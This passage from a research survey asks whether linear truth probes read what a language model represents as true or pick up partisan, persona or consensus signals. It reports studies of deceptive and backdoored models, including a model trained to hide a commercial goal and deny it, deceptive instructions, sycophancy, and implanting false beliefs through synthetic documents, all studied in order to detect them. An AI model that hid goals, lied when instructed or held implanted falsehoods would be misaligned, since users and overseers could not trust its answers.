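The misaligned model's defense of its false claims isn't reliable proof that it believed them. It defended 56% of the false claims it had made, but it also defended plain factual errors at a high rate, and the categories whose probe scores rose most weren't clearly the ones it defended most. For the characters, probe scores were modestly linked to how often the model defended a statement. It defended about 7% of statements with scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

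Fine-tuning a model on partisan news might only teach it to talk like a partisan, or it might change what the model represents as true. The results for historical personas like Darwin suggest that a few hundred examples in a partisan's voice would mostly change how the model talks, but this is an extrapolation.

### Surrounding text and instructions

A probe's score can change even when the model isn't playing a role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed other sentences before the statement they were scoring. They used school science questions and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the smaller Llama 2 model, a logistic-regression probe gave the answers an average score of 0.50 on their own. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting sentences and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

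It is reasonable for evidence to move the score, since a good reader also takes evidence into account, but irrelevant text had a similar effect. Unrelated sentences put in place of the relevant ones moved the score about 90% as much, and random characters moved it about as much as the real evidence had. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probe on statements preceded by supporting or contradicting text, the effect of irrelevant text shrank to a little over half that size.

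They also compared an OLMo model before and after instruction training. In the later layers of the instruction-trained version, the probe's score depended more on whether the preceding text asserted or denied something. This suggests that training made the model more likely to treat earlier text as true. A probe might therefore score a claim differently at the end of a partisan article than on its own, even if the article contained no evidence.

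Results from direct instructions to lie are harder to interpret. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to label statements "True" or "False". It labeled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly with a neutral prompt and 10% when told to be deceptive. In both cases, probes on the middle layers could predict the label the model was about to give. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the factual information survives and that later layers merely choose the opposite word. But they trained the probes to predict the model's labels, not the truth. When a model reverses nearly every answer, a probe that detects the planned word and a probe that detects the truth and reverses it make nearly the same predictions, so the result fits both explanations.

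Some truth probes may also partly detect what the current persona favours. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. Although they gave it no truth labels, the probe still separated true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma 3 27B, presumably because the default assistant prefers saying true things.

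The same probe normally rated harmless tasks well above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because a classifier applied to the same conversations through a separate text-encoding model didn't show it. A direction that matches truth for the default assistant could therefore match something else for another character. On a disputed political claim, even the default assistant's preference might be for one side rather than the truth.

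Developers can also train a model to change character. Quirky models answer correctly for one character and make systematic errors for another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model in *Telling FIBS*. When the prompt lists the user as a business customer, the model recommends renting computer chips from the fictional company Bird Labs, and denies having this goal if asked. It behaves as it did before the training if the prompt lists the user as being on the free plan.

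Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished the model's false denials to business customers from its honest denials of goals it didn't have, with an AUROC of 0.997. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the user was on the free plan. They suggest that the free-plan persona "believes" it has no such goal. It isn't clear that those denials are lies, because the model doesn't act on the goal with free users. Still, a single phrase about the user changed how the probe classified the same words, and a phrase about the user's politics might do so too.

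### Facts that Chinese models are trained to avoid

Models from Chinese developers are a more natural test, because researchers did not have to invent the false answers. The developers train these models to censor certain political subjects. When users ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the models often refuse, change the subject or say something false. They sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they learned at least some of the facts.

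Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, turned this into a test of 90 questions. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, and Qwen3 32B answered every question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, with a limit per topic, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. The answer key contains over 1,500 facts, taken from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and checked with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

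The researchers trained probes on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. In the pair that the paper prints, both examples contain the same sentence, which says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. One follows an instruction to give accurate information, and the other follows an instruction to give false information. The probe's label therefore marks the instruction, not whether the sentence is true. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, a probe trained in a similar way did badly when both answers followed a persona's prompt (0.438 on Llama).

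Even so, the probes could distinguish truthful from untruthful answers on the censored subjects. Casademunt and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models represent their own censored statements as false. The training data was unrelated to the topic, but the choice of probe was not entirely independent of it, because the researchers selected the layer and instruction wording partly by how well the probes did on the ten reserved questions.

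A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and better on the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers showed the censored model its own answer, presented it as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate. On both models, this was nearly as accurate as having the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini judge the answers. Asking the model to confess to errors in its last answer was less dependable. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

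The main advantage of the probe here was that it took less compute, since a model often has to write a long response before it reaches a judgement. The censorship affected what the models told users much more than how they judged someone else's text. If partisan slant works the same way, researchers could find it by asking the question differently, without reading the activations. But slant that comes from pretraining might affect the model's judgement as well as its answers, and then asking differently wouldn't help.

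Later probes did better on the same 90 questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations, mostly artificial ones in which the falsehood is evident from the conversation. They then applied the probes to six models' answers to the questions. All four kinds, including one that simply averages linear probes from several layers, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. On the larger Qwen models, adding a follow-up question about whether the answer was truthful and comparing the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" helped.

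Some of this success comes from easier grading, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above 90 or below 10 on a 0-to-100 scale of deceptiveness. Many political statements fall in between, because they are misleading without being plainly false. The newer models and much larger training set also make it hard to say how much of the improvement over Casademunt and colleagues' probes is real.

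A probe might also detect that a subject is politically sensitive. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compares four models that respond differently to such subjects. In one sample, Qwen2.5 7B wrote propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4 9B answered accurately in 88%. Yet linear probes identified politically sensitive prompts in all four models with 94–99% accuracy, even in categories left out of the probes' training. If a model tends to lie about some of the 90 questions and tell the truth about others, a probe that detects only how sensitive each question is could look like a lie detector. Comparing truthful and false answers to the same question would prevent this.

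American models supplied or applied the answer key in both tests of censored facts. That matters little for well-documented events such as the killings around Tiananmen Square, but it would matter a lot for disputes within American politics, where those models may favor one side.

### Partisan speakers

Few of these experiments involve ordinary left- or right-wing views. Kozlowski and colleagues tested those directly. They trained their probes without any persona, then scored the 360 disputed statements after telling the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. The truth ratings became politically slanted with ordinary linear probes, with probes that use eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and with probes built from the model's representations of words such as "accurate" and "false".

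This appears to conflict with the results for the historical personas, where a change of character hardly made the character's false beliefs look truer. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model replies. In a related analysis of word meanings, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the differences between the liberal and conservative personas were about twice as large at that final token as when averaged over the conversation. A probe there may partly detect the upcoming reply. Kozlowski and colleagues' main model was also much smaller, and it may have learned the answers to disputed claims less well than the fact that there is no luminiferous aether.

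Researchers could test these explanations by giving a model partisan personas and scoring statements about warming and about inflation under Reagan at both tokens, with identical wording for the true and false versions. They could also add forced-opposite examples to the probe's training data. Kozlowski and colleagues' statements lack truth labels, so researchers can't use them to settle the question.

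Even if a probe passed such a test, the way researchers choose the questions would limit what the result shows. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, because they wanted to know whether a probe could recover what the assistant says when it isn't playing a role. This makes sense for the moon landing, but suppose the default assistant wrongly said that inflation rose under Reagan. Researchers would drop the question, and a probe that always agreed with the assistant would still get a perfect score. A probe that resists a persona's views could therefore still share the assistant's own partisan lean.

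## Whether truth, agreement and party occupy separate directions

If a model represents truth and party along different directions in its activations, the right training data could produce a probe that tracks truth without a partisan lean. No linear probe can separate the two if they lie along the same direction.

Most of the evidence on this separation comes from studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. A model that defers to everyone will side with a Democrat in one conversation and a Republican in the next, so agreeing with a user is different from agreeing with a party. But these studies compare being right with agreeing, which is close to the comparison needed for politics. They also show that the geometry is easy to misread.

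### How to compare two directions

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the earlier example with two numbers, the probe trained on easy statements had the direction (2, 4). Its cosine is 0.45 with the truth axis and 0.89 with the axis for what Democrats accept.

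Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A Llama 3.1 8B activation vector has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from the chance average, even though the directions are 84 degrees apart. But this baseline is too strict, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated probes overlap. Probes fitted to shuffled labels would give a fairer baseline.

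A fitted direction is often an average over many examples, and its angle to other directions means little if the individual examples give very different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by measuring the cosine between the average activation difference and the activation difference within each pair of examples.

Two probes can give different results even when the cosine between them is high. In four of Jayabahu's reward-trained models, the truth probe fitted only on ally trials had a final-layer cosine of 0.53–0.59 with the one fitted on both ally and rival trials. That is more than 30 times the chance level, but probes fitted in these two ways could rank the rival trials in opposite orders.

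Researchers can also push the activations along one direction and measure the effect on another property. If $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ have length 1, a push of size $\alpha$ along $\hat u$ changes the score along $\hat v$ by

$$\hat v^\top(h+\alpha\hat u)-\hat v^\top h=\alpha\cos(\hat u,\hat v)$$

If two directions have a cosine of 0.22, shifting the activations by 10 along one changes the score on the other by 2.2. This holds only at the layer where the shift is made. Later layers transform the altered activations, so the effect on the model's answers may be larger or smaller.

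Kozlowski and colleagues tested how well angles predict such side effects. They built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, steered Llama 3.1 8B along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measured how it then rated words on another, such as good–bad. The correlation between the side effect and the cosine of the angle between the two axes was 0.59 when the model had a liberal persona and 0.74 when it had a conservative one. Angles therefore help predict what steering will do, but they leave about 65% of the variation unexplained for the liberal persona and 45% for the conservative one.

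### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

Directions at right angles can still produce scores that rise and fall together. Over a set of test statements, the covariance of the two scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u^\top h,\;v^\top h)=u^\top C\,v$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations for those statements. If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would be proportional to the cosine, and perpendicular directions would give uncorrelated scores. But suppose truth and party each have their own perpendicular direction of length 1, so that

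$$h=\mu+a\,t\,u+b\,p\,v$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is 1 or −1 for its political side, and $a$ and $b$ are positive strengths. The correlation between the scores is then exactly the correlation between $t$ and $p$ in the test set, whatever the angle.

For example, suppose that half of 100 political statements are true, and that Democrats accept 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Truth and acceptance match on 80 statements and differ on 20, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With the same model, the correlation would be 1 on easy statements and 0 on a balanced crossed set. A correlation between truth scores and party scores therefore can't show whether the directions are separate unless the researcher also reports how truth and acceptance were related in the statements.

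### Correct agreement and deferential agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether a model represents agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one. For instance, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model may agree or disagree. They used arithmetic and simple facts, many adapted from Marks and Tegmark's data, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then computed one direction each for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery by taking the average activation for examples of that behavior and subtracting the average for all other examples.

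In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. They then diverged, reaching a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly realigned from layer 30. The direction for flattery stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2. The pattern was similar in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

It is tempting to conclude that the middle layers have two unrelated kinds of agreement, but a simpler picture would give the same numbers. Suppose the model has one vector $G$ for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular vector $T$ for whether the user's claim is true, and that the two simply add. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to $G+T$ and the one for sycophantic agreement to $G-T$. Their cosine is

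$$\frac{\lVert G\rVert^2-\lVert T\rVert^2}{\lVert G\rVert^2+\lVert T\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0.99 means that $T$ is about 7% as long as $G$, and 0.07 means that $T$ is about 93% as long. On this reading, the model has a single agreement direction throughout, and the truth of the claim becomes almost as prominent as agreement by layer 25. Researchers could check this by computing the difference between agreeing and disagreeing separately for true and for false claims. If this reading is correct, the two directions should be the same.

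By layer 25, the activations contain enough information to tell both whether the user is right and whether the model agrees. That is encouraging for truth probes, though the facts tested were undisputed.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3 30B. Pushing it along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, and changed the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. Pushing it against genuine agreement was similarly selective. But a single agreement direction could have produced the same selectivity, because the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. A general push towards agreement could therefore only increase sycophancy, and a general push towards disagreement could only reduce genuine agreement.

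A harder test, which used questions about common misconceptions, largely avoids this problem. The unsteered model endorsed the user's misinformation in about half of its outputs. Steering along the sycophantic direction still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, and the corresponding ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

### Truthfulness, sycophancy and opinions

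Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer after the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They compared the probes' directions in Gemma 3 4B with truthfulness directions from earlier research.

The cosine between the truthfulness and sycophancy directions averaged −0.22, with a spread of 0.12 across attention heads, the separate parts of each attention layer. The minus sign means that moving towards truthfulness also moves slightly away from sycophancy. The chance level is higher here than the 0.016 for the residual stream, because each head's vector is much shorter. For a vector of 256 numbers, it would be about 0.06. About a third of the 32 heads most informative about sycophancy were also among the 32 most informative about truthfulness.

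The effect of steering is also consistent with partial separation. Steering towards truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Steering against sycophancy reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B.

Political conversations involve opinions as well as facts, and models differ in how they represent the two. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual sycophancy, where a model gives in on a false claim it has just corrected, with opinion sycophancy, where it drops its neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. The table shows the results of training a probe or building a steering direction on one kind and applying it to the other.

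| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions almost identically, while Llama represents them mostly separately. Even in Llama, steering with the direction for the other kind changed the sycophancy rate by 11 percentage points for facts and 19 for opinions, compared with 22 and 59 for the matching direction. The two datasets may also differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, as Baez and colleagues acknowledge. But if two models of similar size can differ this much, we can't assume that an angle measured in one model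 on simple facts holds for another model on political claims.

### Separate subspaces that don't explain steering

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows that a model can represent two kinds of agreement differently even when that difference doesn't explain how it responds to steering. He gave Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations and asked whether it agreed. On some topics it usually agreed with whatever the user said, for example both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, it usually agreed only with the correct side.

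Buchan then steered the model along the difference between its average "disagree" and "agree" activations. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%, while agreement with correct facts fell by only 14% from 96%. The starting rates were similar, so ceiling effects can't explain the difference.

The two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both, with a ratio of 0.90–0.97. This rules out the obvious explanation for the gap, that the steering direction lies mostly within the subspace for sycophantic agreement. Other properties that Buchan measured, such as the size of the activations, didn't explain the gap either. He suspects that it arises later, as the model writes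 its answer, or in individual attention heads whose signals mix in the residual stream.

This is a case study of one model, and nearly all the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, so the separate subspaces could reflect the difference between opinions and facts rather than between two ways of agreeing. Even so, a researcher who found separate subspaces for truth and party could not assume that steering one would leave the other unchanged, and would have to test the model's answers to both sides of each dispute.

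### How models represent party

Political side is also easy to read from activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models with about 7 billion parameters to write statements as if they were each of 552 US politicians. Linear probes on the attention heads predicted each politician's position on a left–right scale derived from voting records, and the most accurate probes were mainly on heads in the middle layers. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets that the models imitated.

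*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train probes for each member's party at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70 up to layer 4. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 of 32 and stayed above that; it was about 0.94 at layer 18. When the model was prompted directly for the party, its answers were correct for only 64.4% of the tweets, partly because many have no political content.

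The party direction depends heavily on how the researcher fits it. At layer 18, the difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations had an AUROC of only 0.715. The fitted probe must therefore point in a noticeably different direction, and its cosine similarity with the truth direction could differ too.

Steering along the fitted party direction changed what the model presented as fact. On a $15 minimum wage, the model described a study finding gains for about 41 million workers when steered left, and one finding an annual cost of $1,200 per family when steered right. It also invented quotations from real politicians. Tam didn't measure truth scores or compare the rate of inventions with the unsteered model's, so these examples are only weak evidence that moving along the party direction disturbs truth. Removing the direction also led the model to invent a byline in one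 example.

Post-training seems to weaken the effect of party on the model's text without erasing the party direction. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The standard deviation of scores along the party direction fell from 0.235 to 0.07, and the text became much more balanced. But Tam fitted the direction to the post-trained model, so the earlier model's scores may not measure partisanship. The post-trained model also used 244 different sparse-autoencoder features across the openings, down from 706, so its activations may vary less in general.

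The party direction also reflects more than political views. The feature that contributed most to the post-trained model's score responds to formal, list-like writing, which was more common among the Republican tweets. An overlap between the truth and party directions could therefore come from a shared writing style.

### The missing comparison of truth and party

A limited literature search found no published cosine between a truth direction and a partisan direction, and no clean test of whether steering a model towards truth changes its political answers. The nearest attempt is the steering against hallucination described earlier, which moved some models left and others right. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training on true answers, but that training changed the activations, so the result can't be used to infer the angle between the two directions in the original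 model.

The closest evidence comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who gave language models partisan personas. For disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median score rose from 86% without a persona to 98% with the liberal one, and fell well below 50% with the conservative one. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, though one kind of probe dropped from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. In most of the eight models they tested, the gap between personas appeared about 40–50% of the way through the layers. The party signal in Llama 3.1 8B stabilizes at roughly the same point, but the similar depth alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

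Switching from the liberal to the conservative persona lowers the truth scores of liberal claims and raises those of conservative claims. Averaged over both, these changes could cancel, and a direction for "the persona is conservative" could then be perpendicular to the truth direction. A single cosine between the two directions could therefore miss the effect. The score depends on whether the persona's side matches the claim's side, and a direction for either side alone doesn't represent that match.

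The angle may also depend on the model's persona. Kozlowski and colleagues found that their liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were nearly perpendicular when the model had no persona. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 with the liberal persona and −0.47 with the conservative one. One of their 33 axes is true–false, but they don't discuss its angle with the liberal–conservative axis.

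Researchers could test this directly with little compute. They could fit a truth probe and a party probe to the same layer and token of Llama 3.1 8B, compute the cosine with and without partisan personas, and compare it with a baseline from shuffled labels. They should include more than one truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their "true" and "false" directions had an effective rank of 1.93, where 2 would mean two independent directions, so party could be perpendicular to "true" and still overlap with "false". They could then steer along each direction and measure both the accuracy and the political side of the model's answers to a set of true and false claims from both parties. To separate agreement with the user from agreement with a party, they would need Democratic and Republican users who each assert all four kinds of claim, which makes eight combinations.

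### What separate directions would establish

Even if truth and party were separate directions, existing truth probes might still mix them. This happens in the example with two numbers, where truth and Democrats' acceptance are perpendicular.

Separation also wouldn't show that the truth direction gives the right answers. Suppose slanted training text had taught the model that inflation rose under Reagan. The model would have stored one side's mistake as an ordinary fact, so the false statement would score high along the truth direction even if the cosine between the two directions were zero.

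Overlap between the truth and party directions wouldn't prove bias either. If one party's tweets contained more false claims, a party direction fitted to tweets from both parties would pick up some of the difference between true and false, even in a model that represented truth and party separately. Fitting both directions to a crossed set, in which each side's statements are true equally often, would remove this source of overlap.

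## When a probe's score on a disputed question could count as knowledge

A high score on a disputed claim counts as knowledge only if the probe reads what the model represents as true, rather than what some judge would call true. The model must also be right, and not just by luck. Researchers call the problem of meeting the first condition "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its answers state it.

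### Two reporters that agree on easy questions

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, but people who watch the video can't see that anything was tampered with.

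One possible remedy is to add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and says whether that is inside the vault.
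- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy cases, people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when someone fakes the video well enough to fool people. The translator then gives the answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator gives the answer that it is safe. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator fits the data better than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

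A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and statements like "Paris is in France" are its easy cases. A linear probe can't simulate anybody by itself, but it can pick up a judgement that the model has already computed, such as what a particular kind of writer would say. (Burns expected such features to be few, and Farquhar and colleagues expected many.)

On disputed claims, a probe might be tracking the judgement of an expert body such as the IPCC, the average writer in the training text, or a partisan. A crossed set would show whether it is tracking a partisan's judgement. The average writer's influence is harder to detect, because outsiders rarely know which version of a claim the training text asserts more often. An expert body's is the hardest to detect, because researchers usually take their labels from one. Fitting the probe to those labels makes this worse, since a probe that predicts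 the labeller's verdicts will reproduce the labeller's errors too.

The vault also differs from politics in that its predictor understands plans that people can't follow, whereas a language model has learned about politics almost entirely from what people wrote. If every source contained the same mistake, the model might have no more accurate knowledge for a probe to detect. Inflation under Reagan is a more hopeful case, since the training text probably includes the official price figures. A model could have learned from them that inflation fell, even if most political commentators in that text said the opposite.

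### Estimating the effects of truth and party

To tell the reporters apart, researchers could score a large crossed set and estimate how much each property of a statement contributes to its score. A linear regression would do this:

$$s_i=\beta_0+\beta_T T_i+\beta_S S_i+\beta_C C_i+\beta_F F_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the probe's score for statement $i$. $T_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and $S_i$ is 1 if the left accepts it more and 0 if the right does. $C_i$ is the share of specialists who accept it, $F_i$ is its familiarity (for example, the average log-probability the model assigns to its words), and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. A direct translator should have a large truth effect $\beta_T$ and almost no other effects. A simulated partisan should have a large $\beta_S$, and a simulated expert body should have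 a large $\beta_C$.

The table below gives invented average scores for a probe on such a set. It leaves out consensus and familiarity to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented average score | More accepted on the left | More accepted on the right |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False statements | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The truth effect is the average difference between true and false statements from the same side:

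$$\frac{(0.9-0.4)+(0.6-0.1)}{2}=0.5$$

The political effect is the average difference between the sides for statements that are equally true:

$$\frac{(0.9-0.6)+(0.4-0.1)}{2}=0.3$$

So this probe's left tilt is more than half as large as its response to truth. But if every statement scored close to its group's average, a threshold of 0.5 would classify all of them correctly and the AUROC would be a perfect 1, since the lowest true group averages 0.6 and the highest false group 0.4. The tilt shows up if we use the same scores to separate left-leaning from right-leaning statements. The left-leaning group then scores higher in three of the four left-right pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A probe with no tilt would get 0.5.

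Real scores vary within each group, and this variation lets the tilt cause errors. Suppose the scores are roughly normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The probe would wrongly reject about 25% of the right's true statements but only 0.4% of the left's. It would also wrongly accept about 25% of the left's false statements but only 0.4% of the right's. Overall accuracy would still be 87%.

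The tilt causes more errors on claims the model knows less about. If the truth effect fell to 0.2 while the political effect stayed at 0.3, the average scores (still centred on 0.5) would be 0.75 for the left's true statements, 0.45 for the right's true ones, 0.55 for the left's false ones and 0.25 for the right's false ones. The probe would misclassify the right's true statements and the left's false ones. No other threshold would fix this, because the left's false statements score higher than the right's true ones. A probe that passed a test on famous disputes could therefore fail on obscure ones.

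### Separating truth from consensus and familiarity

Expert consensus is much harder to separate from truth than party is, because the two nearly always coincide on claims with trustworthy labels. If their correlation across the test statements were 0.95, the variance of the estimated truth effect would be larger than with no correlation by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.95^2}\approx 10$$

so researchers would need about ten times as many statements for the same precision. Old errors don't help much. A model trained on modern text has learned that today's specialists reject the bad-air theory of cholera, so truth and present consensus agree about it.

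Two other kinds of statement might help show whether a probe does more than reflect expert opinion. One is facts that have a clear answer but that no expert body has ruled on, such as how a particular senator voted. The other is claims on which specialists changed their minds after the model's training data ended. A probe that scored the new view as true would be doing more than reflecting the expert opinion in that data. But this could happen only if the data already contained enough evidence for the new view, which is probably the case for few political claims.

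Familiarity should also be measured separately. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. When a model makes an error by drawing on real associations with the subject, its activations largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail. Errors without such associations form a separate cluster that is easy to detect. Political falsehoods probably more often draw on real associations. "Vaccines cause autism", for example, links two topics that often appear together in text.

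The test would also have to establish what the model has learned. Asking whether inflation fell under Reagan could trigger the bias under study, so it would be better to ask for the inflation rates in 1980 and 1988. If the model gives the right figures and the probe still scores "inflation fell" as false, ignorance can't explain the score. Researchers should also keep all the statements about one dispute together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could learn the answer to that dispute instead of a general truth direction.

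### The nearest published test

A limited literature search found no published study that estimates all four effects for a truth probe. The closest is the PolitiFact test by Canavan and colleagues, in which nearly every method followed political stance more than correctness. They didn't measure expert consensus or familiarity, but their code and data are public, so other researchers could add both measures.

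The exception in that test was a combination of up to 256 directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which activations vary most. That result isn't enough to recommend the method for political claims. It didn't solve the general problem, according to a summary on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In a second test, where the task was to classify online comments as sexually explicit or not, the PCA combination and most other methods tracked toxicity instead, because it was the more prominent property. Choosing the PCA combination because it did well on PolitiFact statements would also mean relying on labels, which don't exist for a dispute that is still open.

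*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) ran a similar analysis on people, comparing the errors of crowd workers who judged political statements from the United States and Australia. The errors depended on the statement's party, but not on whether the worker's politics matched it. Workers overrated statements from the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 points on average, compared with 0.08 for the Australian Liberal Party, while Republican and Democratic statements got similar ratings. This kind of analysis can detect a tilt towards one party's statements even when raters don't favour their own side. The equivalent for a probe would be to vary both the statement's side and the persona's side.

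### Implanting false facts

Researchers can teach a model something false and see how a probe responds, though they can't change what people have said about Reagan. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. Some described plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. Others were subtle technical errors, and a few contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

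Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it is true. A language model then produced varied articles, textbooks and other documents consistent with that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They also tried putting the claim in a persuasive system prompt, and editing the model's parameters directly.

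The documents changed the model's behaviour well beyond its answer to one question. After training on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. For most kinds of claim, it also defended the new claim against another model over four turns. It usually maintained the claim even when told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The effect was less consistent for claims that contradicted basic science. The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

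Slocum and colleagues then fitted an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe usually scored the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. A direct translator would do the same, because it reports what the model has learned, whether or not it is true. Such a score helps show what the model believes, but a false belief isn't knowledge.

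The ordinary probe also wrongly gave high scores to claims from the system prompt, although the model often abandoned them under pressure. A high score therefore doesn't even show that a belief is stable. Challenging the model's answer is a simple additional check that doesn't depend on the probe.

A stricter probe did better at spotting the implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, including the implanted ones with their correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. When the claims had been implanted by training the model on documents, the probe caught most of the false ones. But it missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. For these, they found no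 direction that separated the falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

Even when the stricter probe flagged a false statement, the model may not have disbelieved it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe responded partly to whether a statement seemed hypothetical and partly to whether it seemed normal. Their synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected traces of that style. The post *two challenges for elk* discusses the more general problem of how to tell a model's beliefs apart from its other representations.

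### An experiment with evidence and political sources

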